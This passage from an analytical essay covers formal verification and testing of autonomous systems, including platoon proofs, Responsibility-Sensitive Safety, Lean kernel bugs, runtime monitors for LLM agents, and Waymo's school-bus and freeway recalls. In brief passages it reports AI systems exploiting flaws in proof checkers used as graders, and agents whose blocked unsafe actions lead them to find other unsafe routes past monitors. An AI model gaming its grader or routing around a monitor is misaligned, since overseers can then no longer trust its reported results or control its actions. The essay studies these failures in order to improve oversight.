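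Fisher and colleagues found a similar fault in a program for controlling a satellite. If a broken fuel line knocked the satellite off course, the program planned a way back. If the program then received a message to go somewhere else, it could try to reach both places at once. The researchers discovered this because their attempt at a proof failed.

Their checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual code and tries every combination of incoming information, so nobody has to model the outside world. The results are therefore about what the agent chooses given its beliefs, and not about what happens next. The basic safety requirement has this form:

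if the agent believes that achieving X will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends X

The researchers translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into properties of this kind for an unmanned aircraft. One was that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes the aircraft's direction is to the right.

They defend this approach by arguing that no model of the world is perfect and that people judge one another in the same way. In their view, a rescue robot that leaves a collapsed building because its sensors missed a survivor under the rubble has made the best decision it could. They consider it most important to show that a machine never knowingly chooses danger, since few safeguards would work against a "vindictive" robot.

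That order of priorities is backwards for artificial stupidity. A typical case is a machine that acts sensibly on a false belief, and Fisher and colleagues leave the accuracy of beliefs to a separate analysis. The method is still useful against the other typical case, in which the machine has the right information but follows a bad rule.

### Verifying a platoon

The study that Umbrello and Yampolskiy cite in support of verifiable BDI agents is by Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. The platoon's vehicles drive about 5 metres apart behind a professional driver. A vehicle joins the middle of the line like this:

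1. It asks the leader's agent for a place.
2. The leader tells the vehicle behind that place to drop back until there is a gap of about 17 metres, and then agrees to the request.
3. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
4. Automatic speed control takes over and brings the vehicle to within 20 metres of the one ahead.
5. Automatic steering takes over, and the leader tells the vehicle behind to close up.

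Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check the code of a single following vehicle. They proved that it never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed, never switches on automatic speed control unless it believes it has changed lane, and never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. A vehicle that did nothing would satisfy all these prohibitions, so they also proved that a vehicle that asks to join and receives agreement eventually starts to change lane, if it isn't already in the correct lane.

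This took about 12 hours of computing for one agent. AJPF was too slow for a whole platoon and couldn't handle time, so the researchers checked timing with another program, Uppaal. They built a model of a leader and three followers by hand, and reduced each agent to the messages it receives and sends. Engineers had estimated that a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds and a change of spacing 5 to 15. Uppaal took under three seconds to prove that no vehicle receives permission to join before another has made room for it, and that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds.

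Kamali and colleagues also proved a theorem that joins the two proofs, because separate proofs don't automatically amount to a proof about the whole system. For the agent check, they loosened the model of the surroundings, for example by replacing "a reply arrives within three seconds" with "a reply arrives eventually". The loosened model allows everything the real system can do and more, so any property that is always true in it is also true in the real system. For the timing check, they could leave out the agents' internal reasoning because it takes almost no time. The theorem works only because no requirement combines an agent's reasoning with timing, as "the agent will believe within five seconds that it has permission" would.

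The proofs also assume that vehicles always adjust their spacing on time, although they may be late in changing lane, and that the leader handles one request at a time. They assume, too, that the systems that steer and keep the distance work correctly. Kamali and colleagues left checking those systems to the standard methods of control engineering.

The agent also lacks any procedure for late messages. The researchers wanted the platoon to keep a safe formation during a short delay and to break up during a long one. Adding these procedures gave the agent so many possible states that AJPF could no longer prove anything, so the researchers left them out, even though real platoons will encounter late messages. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) later reused the agent with minor changes and didn't have to repeat the earlier proofs, so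 extending such a system piece by piece at least takes less work.

### A safe distance and its premises

Proofs about speed and distance need algebra instead of a search. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driving systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash. They can't prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop them from hitting it.

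The simplest rule is about not hitting the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car goes on accelerating until it responds and then brakes fairly gently. The rear car needs a gap of at least

*v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can also use. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

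Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared, and braking by the rear car of at least 4. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, or 68.2 metres in all. The safe gap then depends on how hard the front car can brake:

| Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Front car's stopping distance | Safe gap |
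|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 m | 43.2 m |
| 10 | 20 m | 48.2 m |
| No limit | 0 m | 68.2 m |

When the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the rear car must brake after its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It may not start moving again while the gap is too short. A proof by induction shows that these rules prevent rear-end crashes. The car sets off with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, it was safe a moment earlier, so the required response prevents a crash until the danger is over. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again.

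If engineers assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, a rear car that has kept exactly 43.2 metres away and obeyed the rule throughout needs 5 more metres to stop than it has, and it hits the stopped car at about 23 km/h.

The rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are. Assuming stronger brakes covers more cases, but if the car assumed no limit, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to set the values the formula uses. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, points out that RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. The choice between 43 and 48 metres is also a value judgement, but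 the formula makes it easy to see and dispute.

A computer has since checked the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how researchers wrote the rules for driving along a lane in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that the rules prevent collisions. The proof makes an error in the algebra very unlikely, but it does not show whether 8 is the right number.

### Wrong rules and false beliefs

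A correct proof can also show that code follows a bad rule. A checker could have proved that Uber's software always waited one second before emergency braking, because Uber had specified that delay. Verification compares code with a specification, so it cannot address the specification gap.

A proof about an agent's choices also doesn't protect against false beliefs, as with the imagined BDI agent in Uber's car. Fisher and colleagues deal with this by stating their assumptions openly. If the rescue robot's sensors always detect a person who is there, and its motors work, then it either finds the person or the area is empty. Engineers then know what to test separately, which is a considerable practical advantage. But they already know that a camera in city traffic doesn't detect every pedestrian. They can only measure how often it misses one, so the guarantee for the whole car is no better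 than that measurement.

### Proofs about learned parts

Engineers would prefer to prove that the perception software is correct, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They can specify a weaker property, such as that a network must give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one. Proving this could rule out some of the sudden label changes between similar frames that Burton and colleagues described, but only near the images someone had chosen to check. A network that confidently mislabels an image would still pass.

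Even the modest version is hard to prove. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1) for an input *x* between 0 and 2, and engineers want to prove that the result is never negative. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, but these bounds alone show only that the result is at least −1. A verifier can prove this by splitting the range at 1. Below 1, the second term is zero, so the result can't be negative. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so again the result can't be negative. But every unit in a network may need a split like this, and each split can double the number of cases.

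*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a range of tools for this work and a competition, VNN-COMP, that compares them. Much of the tools' progress comes from finding tighter bounds, which reduce the number of splits needed.

Learned controllers are more promising than learned perception. They have few inputs, each with a physical meaning, such as a car's speed or its distance from the centre of the lane, so engineers can write down which states are safe. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one leading tool, explains how to train a controller together with a certificate of its stability. The certificate is a function that works rather like the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the function's value falls at every step, the system must settle down. The verifier searches for a state in which the value doesn't fall.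 If it finds one, the engineers retrain the controller and certificate with that state included, and they repeat this until the search finds nothing. Such a proof still relies on equations for how the vehicle moves, and worn tyres or an icy road can make those equations wrong.

### Whether anything can verify the verifier

All these proofs depend on the software that checks them. Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that this dependence has no end, because every verifier must itself be verified. The chain usually stops at a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking raises the probability that a proof is right but never makes it certain. Yampolskiy considers AI even harder to verify, because it learns new behaviour and acts in situations its designers didn't know about, and he concludes that it is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

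Although real, the regress is a weak reason to distrust any particular machine, because it applies equally to the calculations for a bridge, and bridge engineers need a low enough chance of error rather than certainty. Yampolskiy accepts something similar about his own argument, which he says is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". He also cites the finding that no general procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it obeys a given set of rules. Engineers don't need one, because they can write their agent in a form that a checker can handle, as Kamali and colleagues did. Yampolskiy's point about unfamiliar situations is stronger because it concerns the model of the world rather than the checker.

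Lean is a programming language in which people also write proofs, and it accepts a proof only if a small program, the kernel, approves every step. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several kernels written by different people, so a mistake in one should show up when another checks the same proof. If two kernels each accepted one in a thousand false proofs, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million.

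That independence failed in July. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) recounts how someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, one of the independent kernels, accepted it. Three days later, a programmer traced the supposed disproof to a bug that let anyone "prove" that 0 = 1. A fix was available the next day.

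Exploiting the bug took carefully engineered code, so a proof written in good faith was unlikely to trigger it. That is less reassuring if the proof comes from an AI trained to get proofs accepted, because the kernel is then its grader, and earlier experiments showed models learning to exploit flaws in their graders. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the bug that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that this would keep happening.

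Users can catch some false proofs by checking what a proof assumes. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed how to prove the theorem in a few lines with Lean 4.33.1. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition of a text operation gave a different result from the compiled code, and a contradiction like that is enough to prove anything. The kernel wasn't at fault. The proof used an optional feature that trusts the compiler, which appeared in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions. Checking that list would not have exposed the false proofs in July, because it was empty for them.

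### A small monitor for a large planner

These methods are far from able to prove that a whole self-driving car is safe, but proving something about a small part of it may be enough. The planner can be complicated and opaque if a simple, verified monitor checks each action and overrides the dangerous ones. RSS suits this arrangement because the monitor needs only two speeds, a distance and the agreed values, and it brakes when the gap is too short, whatever the planner has chosen. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites an older form of the idea, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complicated one. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its proved model and uses them in simulation to detect when a car's behaviour departs from the model.

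But a monitor is only as reliable as the information it receives. In Tempe, it would have received the same reports as Uber's planner, that a static object stood outside the car's path. Independent sensors for the monitor would help, but they would add hardware and cause more false alarms.

The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Braking is usually right for a car that is following too closely, but in San Francisco, a monitor that enforced Cruise's pullover rule would still have made the car drag the woman.

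Developers now build monitors for software agents as well. Most check one action at a time against rules such as "never delete a database". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines monitors that follow the whole sequence of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of ordinary steps. Reading a confidential file is often fine, and so is e-mailing a stranger, but an e-mail sent to a stranger shortly after the file is read may be a leak. The researchers replayed recorded runs instead of using live agents, which let them compare different rules on identical behaviour.

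In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules also raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, if 10 of every 1,000 runs were harmful and the monitor caught all 10, it would also interrupt about 290 of the 990 harmless runs, so roughly 97% of its alarms would be false.

Rules written for a particular job should raise fewer false alarms, but they are harder to get right. The policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules plus numerous lists of exceptions. The paper describes writing such policies as tedious and error-prone, and therefore verifies the policy itself. A user states what the rules should achieve, for instance that secret data never reaches the text the agent works from, and a language model tries to write a Lean proof that the rules guarantee this for sequences of any length. If the proof succeeds, a person can judge that one-sentence goal instead of the 24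 rules, which is much easier.

An agent whose unsafe actions are blocked may still do little useful work. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%. In another, of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The finding rests on a single study, and they give seven of the field's nine main findings the lowest possible grade for certainty, so the true effect could be very different. The explanation is plausible, however, because a monitor removes options from an agent without changing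 its objective.

### When AI writes the proofs

For decades, the most practical objection to formal verification was how much work it took. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took eleven person-years, and that the verified code for CompCert, a C compiler, is more than three times the size of the compiler. Few companies would do that much work on a program they planned to change the next month.

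AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language over a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, including that its programs use memory safely, while he never touched the code. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a system that proved 62.3% of 77 programming tasks in Lean, compared with 7.8% in an earlier test of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. By September, Anthropic had published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits says was 13 million lines long.

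AI also produces far more code that needs verifying. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), de Moura notes that AI agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody had proved it correct.

An AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The blogger kirancodes describes an unusually thorough outside test of this program in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Kirancodes removed the proofs, so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and had a Claude agent attack the rest. In 105 million runs on malformed input, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. A part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, crashed when given a tiny file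 labelled as enormous. Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs to run, could write past the end of its memory.

This is strong evidence that proofs work where people apply them. But the theorem about zlib is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller. A program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged would satisfy the theorem, since decompressing would return the original.

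Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often AI-written programs pass verification even though little has been proved about them. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from earlier research. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when a program finishes. For these programs, verification showed little more than that they were well formed and would eventually stop. Because the method did not require postconditions, Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single verification rate.

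A postcondition can be too weak. For example, suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 0 passes. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list isn't enough either, because 1,000 would pass. The postcondition must also require that the result be in the list.

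In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, one AI agent writes a specification, and the system rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to it. Even so, 11% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. The researchers treat these failures as a rough measure of how often the specification didn't capture what the problem asked for, though some programs may have failed for other reasons.

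Requirements written in English are even harder to translate when they describe an agent's actions. Dantas and colleagues report that language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time on one benchmark. A proof based on a wrong translation could be worse than no proof, because people would trust it.

Some teams therefore combine proofs with tests. De Moura describes how the developers of Cedar, a system that decides who may access what, prove properties of a compact model in Lean and compare the model with the working software on about 100 million random cases every night. They release a version only when the proofs and tests are up to date. The comparison checks that the software matches the model. Researchers can check a specification itself with Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on answers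 that people have already marked as right or wrong. It would expose the rule that let 0 pass as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 if the tests included a wrong answer like 0.

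## Searching for failures before release

A test can expose a bad rule only if it includes a case that the rule handles badly, and a car on public roads will meet cases that nobody chose to test. To find such cases, engineers analyse what the car could do wrong, search in simulation and drive many miles. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, because its cars drive with nobody at the wheel and it must report safety defects to regulators.

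### One hazard, step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for listing what a system could do wrong before anything goes wrong. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not a part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. It notes that older methods work best when engineers can trace a failure to a faulty component, but that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

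When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a small stop sign, and drivers must generally stop and wait. Suppose engineers want to know how a driverless car might fail to do so.

Engineers begin with the *loss*, the outcome they want to prevent, which here is the car hitting a child. The *hazard* is a system state that can lead to the loss, in this case the car moving past a stopped bus while children may be crossing. Engineers can control whether the car is moving when a child runs into the road, but not whether the child does so.

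Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of what gives commands to what and what information comes back. The driving software commands the brakes, motor and steering, and the sensors return information about the street. Remote assistants, who can answer queries from the software, appear above it in the diagram. Above them are the managers who decide which version of the software the cars run.

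The engineers then go through the commands one at a time and look for *unsafe control actions*. STPA lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Problem | Example with the command to stop |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give the command | The car drives past the bus without slowing |
| The software gives it where it does harm | The car stops on a railway crossing behind the bus |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The car starts braking only when it is level with the bus |
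| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops, then sets off while the stop arm is still out |

Each row leads to a requirement. For the last row, the requirement is that a vehicle stopped for a school bus must stay stopped until the bus's arm is in and its lights are off.

The final step is to find *causal scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. A car might set off too soon for reasons like these:

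- A passing truck hides the stop arm, and the software treats the arm as gone.
- The software wrongly calculates that the car is in the bus's way, and a rule about making way outranks the rule about staying put.
- A remote assistant gives the software a wrong answer about the bus.

The second and third come from real events, so they were easy to write down afterwards, but an analyst working beforehand might have missed them. STPA makes such cases more likely to be found, because an analyst can ask what could make the car set off again without knowing about any particular accident. But it gives no probabilities, and the analyst can't tell whether the list of scenarios is complete.

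The same steps work for software agents. If an agent can back up a folder and delete it, deleting it first is an "out of order" unsafe control action. Barrett and colleagues provide prompts for finding AI-related causes in each part of such a system, including the controller's model of its environment, the sensors and any delays. They considered only a simple arrangement with one controller, so their work doesn't yet cover groups of agents or systems that modify themselves.

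### Hazards without a malfunction

A car can set off too soon even when nothing in it is broken, and the car industry covers hazards of this kind in a separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It applies when a system works as built but its specification or performance isn't good enough, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Turing made nearly the same distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion.

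ISO 21448 classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. Developers have to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous situations. They test the car in each known one, then improve the software or keep the car out of situations it can't handle. They search for unknown ones through analysis, varied simulation and long drives. Nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown, so developers set a limit on the remaining risk and collect evidence that the car meets it. They must also keep watching for new hazards after release.

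A developer needs some way to put all this evidence together, and UL 4600 supplies one. The standard dates from 2020, and Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, led the work on it. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of one might look like this:

- Claim: the car is acceptably safe around school buses in Austin
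  - It recognises a stopped bus with active signals (evidence: results on recorded encounters)
  - It stays stopped until the signals end (evidence: simulation and track tests)
  - Remote assistants answer questions about buses correctly (evidence: audits of past answers)

UL 4600 includes long lists of topics that developers must address or justify leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't set a number of test miles or define "safe enough", so a developer can present a weak argument neatly, and much depends on the assessor. Its most useful requirement may be measurements that would show when a claim is false. If one car drives off while a school bus's stop arm is out, the claim that cars stay stopped needs attention that day, even though a single event won't change the fleet's crash rate.

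### Searching for the likeliest crash

Engineers can simulate the same bus stop as often as they like. They describe a scenario by quantities they can vary, such as the car's speed, its distance from the bus and the moment a child steps out. With ten values for each quantity, five quantities make 100,000 combinations and ten quantities make ten billion. Engineers can sample combinations at random instead of running them all, but most of those runs will end without a failure. If one run in a million ends in a crash, they will need about a million runs to see one.

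Adaptive stress testing replaces random sampling with a search. A second program controls the surroundings, including how a pedestrian moves and how much error the sensors add. It learns by trial and error which choices end in a crash. Without some restraint it would just throw pedestrians under the wheels, so its score favours likely events:

score = sum of the logarithms of its choices' probabilities − a large penalty if nothing crashes

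Suppose one crash requires two ordinary events, each with a probability of 0.5, and one bizarre event with a probability of 0.001, for a combined probability of 0.00025. Another crash requires three mildly unusual events, each with a probability of 0.1, for a combined probability of 0.001. The search ranks the second crash higher because it is four times as likely. Engineers might overlook it because none of its events looks alarming.

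*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied this to cars. A simulated car approached a crosswalk while the search controlled the pedestrians and the sensor errors. The paper compared Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of choices and spends most effort on the promising branches, with reinforcement learning using a neural network. Reinforcement learning found crashes that were more likely to occur, and it used the simulator fewer times. The car followed a simple driving model, so the crashes are not evidence about any company's software.

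A year later, Corso and colleagues reported that the search tended to find crashes that no car could have avoided, and that it kept finding the same kinds of crash. When they built knowledge of driving into the score, the search found more varied and more useful failures.

The designers of a search also have to specify what counts as a failure, and that specification has its own gaps. None of the school-bus violations behind Waymo's 2025 recall ended in a collision, so a search that counted only collisions could have reproduced every violation without recording a failure.

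### How many miles are enough

Engineers can also let the car drive and count what goes wrong. If failures happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

95% upper bound on *r* = 3.0 ÷ *n*

A software agent that has finished 300 jobs without a wrongful deletion could still make one in 1% of jobs. If the true rate were higher than 1%, a clean record of 300 jobs would turn up less than 5% of the time. At 10,000 jobs a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 wrongful deletions a day. The same calculation applies to any repeated task.

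Road deaths are rare per mile, so a company must drive a very large number of miles to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death. The requirement rises as human driving gets safer, and at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles it would be 273 million miles.

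Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting an upper limit on it, requires about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to its square root. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish that a car is safe before release by test driving alone.

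#### Rare situations and new software

Even 275 million clean miles would prove less than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. Miles driven in Phoenix are poor evidence of how a car will handle snow. The same failure rate can also come from a few causes or from very many. If ten situations cause failures equally often, fixing one removes a tenth of the risk. If a thousand do, fixing one removes only a thousandth, and engineers could repair a fault every month for years without reducing the risk much.

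Nobody knows which description fits Waymo better. In May 2026 it recalled software because cars on faster roads might slow but not stop for a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep running into unexpected situations as the company expands to more cities, as would happen if the failures had a long list of rare causes.

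The formula also assumes that the software stays the same, so strictly, every update restarts the count. Engineers reasonably argue that most of an old record still applies if they changed only one part, but that isn't true when the change affects how other parts behave. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change of this kind.

#### Whether good behaviour is enough

Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026) that evaluations of AI rely too heavily on behaviour. In his view, trusting an autonomous system also depends on how it uses its knowledge to reach decisions and whether it can understand the norms that govern what it does.

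Two cars can wait correctly at every school bus in a test for different reasons, one because the stop arm is out and the other because its sensors detect children nearby. They behave differently only when the arm is out and the last child is hidden behind the bus, where the second car would fail to wait. A tester could expose the difference by staging that case, but would have to suspect it first. Examining how the cars make decisions is a good way to find out what to suspect.

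The demand that a machine understand norms is harder to defend, because people trust lifts, which don't understand anything. But a lift operates in very few kinds of situation, so engineers can test nearly all of them. They can't do that for the machines Sifakis is writing about.

He also says that safety-critical systems have to achieve a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. By the rule above, testing for that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars running around the clock would need 34 years, and nobody could update their software during that time.

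### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had already driven many miles when they began passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened *Investigation PE25013* (2025) on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo car driving around one. Video of the incident, from Atlanta, showed children getting off the bus.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software is designed to move cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, which is sensible when a bus is trying to pull out. But a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on while the school bus's lights were still flashing.

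These features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car at a bus stop was in the way. As in Tempe, a rule that looked harmless depended on another part of the system, and this time the other part changed. Driving before that release could not have revealed the fault, because the combination that caused it didn't exist yet.

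Sifakis distinguishes goals that a system must respect continuously, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that it reaches and then sets aside, such as completing a parking manoeuvre. Waiting for a bus's stop arm belongs to the first group, because a car should wait for as long as the arm is out, while getting out of the bus's way belongs to the second. Waymo's cars had ranked getting out of the way above waiting, and the company's repair reversed that order.

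Waymo's monitoring led to a fix fairly quickly. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on past the arm. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 10 December it filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles.

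Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quotes Waymo's statement that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

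#### After the fix

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

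This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall. The car's software had stopped for the bus and sent an assistant the right question, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB is still investigating the cause. The assistant may have had a poor view, too little time, or an office procedure that encouraged quick answers. Another question is why the system's design let one person's "no" release the car. Engineers could require a second answer before a car moves past anything that might be a school bus, though this would mean some long waits behind parked ones.

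On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said its fix was complete. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

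According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That reply and NHTSA's statement can both be true, since the later incidents may have clustered between November and March. The original fault produced 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly twenty school weeks between the start of April and early November. As a rough estimate using the rule of three, receiving none puts the new rate at no more than about a tenth of the old one.

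This assumes that police and school districts kept issuing citations as before. A citation is only a proxy for a violation, since somebody has to see the violation and decide to act. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't check the trend directly.

The query is meant to find out why the later incidents happened. The old rule may not have caused them. As the January case suggests, wrong answers from remote assistants could produce the same violation even if the rule had been fully repaired, and so could a failure to detect the lights. Each cause needs a different fix, and the first fix may have worked as intended.

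The same caution applies to a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The crash happened close to an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) records a crossing guard and other children nearby, which might have been reason enough for a driver to slow down. Investigators haven't established whether the car was going too fast or whether any driver could have stopped in time.

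### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had more trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking closed freeway ramps and into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May entries into construction zones to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a misreading of the situation, while swerving into a closed lane to avoid something less dangerous is a fault in how the software ranks risks. The new software addressed both problems and also slowed the car whenever it detected a possible construction zone. Every driverless car had it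 by 29 June.

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn, at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes an entry by three cars on Route 101 on 5 November. If these are the same three cars, only the later date would mean that the update had failed too.

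On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and a pattern of entries that earlier measures hadn't fixed. The DMV also pointed to a car that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities but kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

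Waymo answered that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after roughly two dozen entries in seven months. The DMV has set no timetable for reopening the freeways and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

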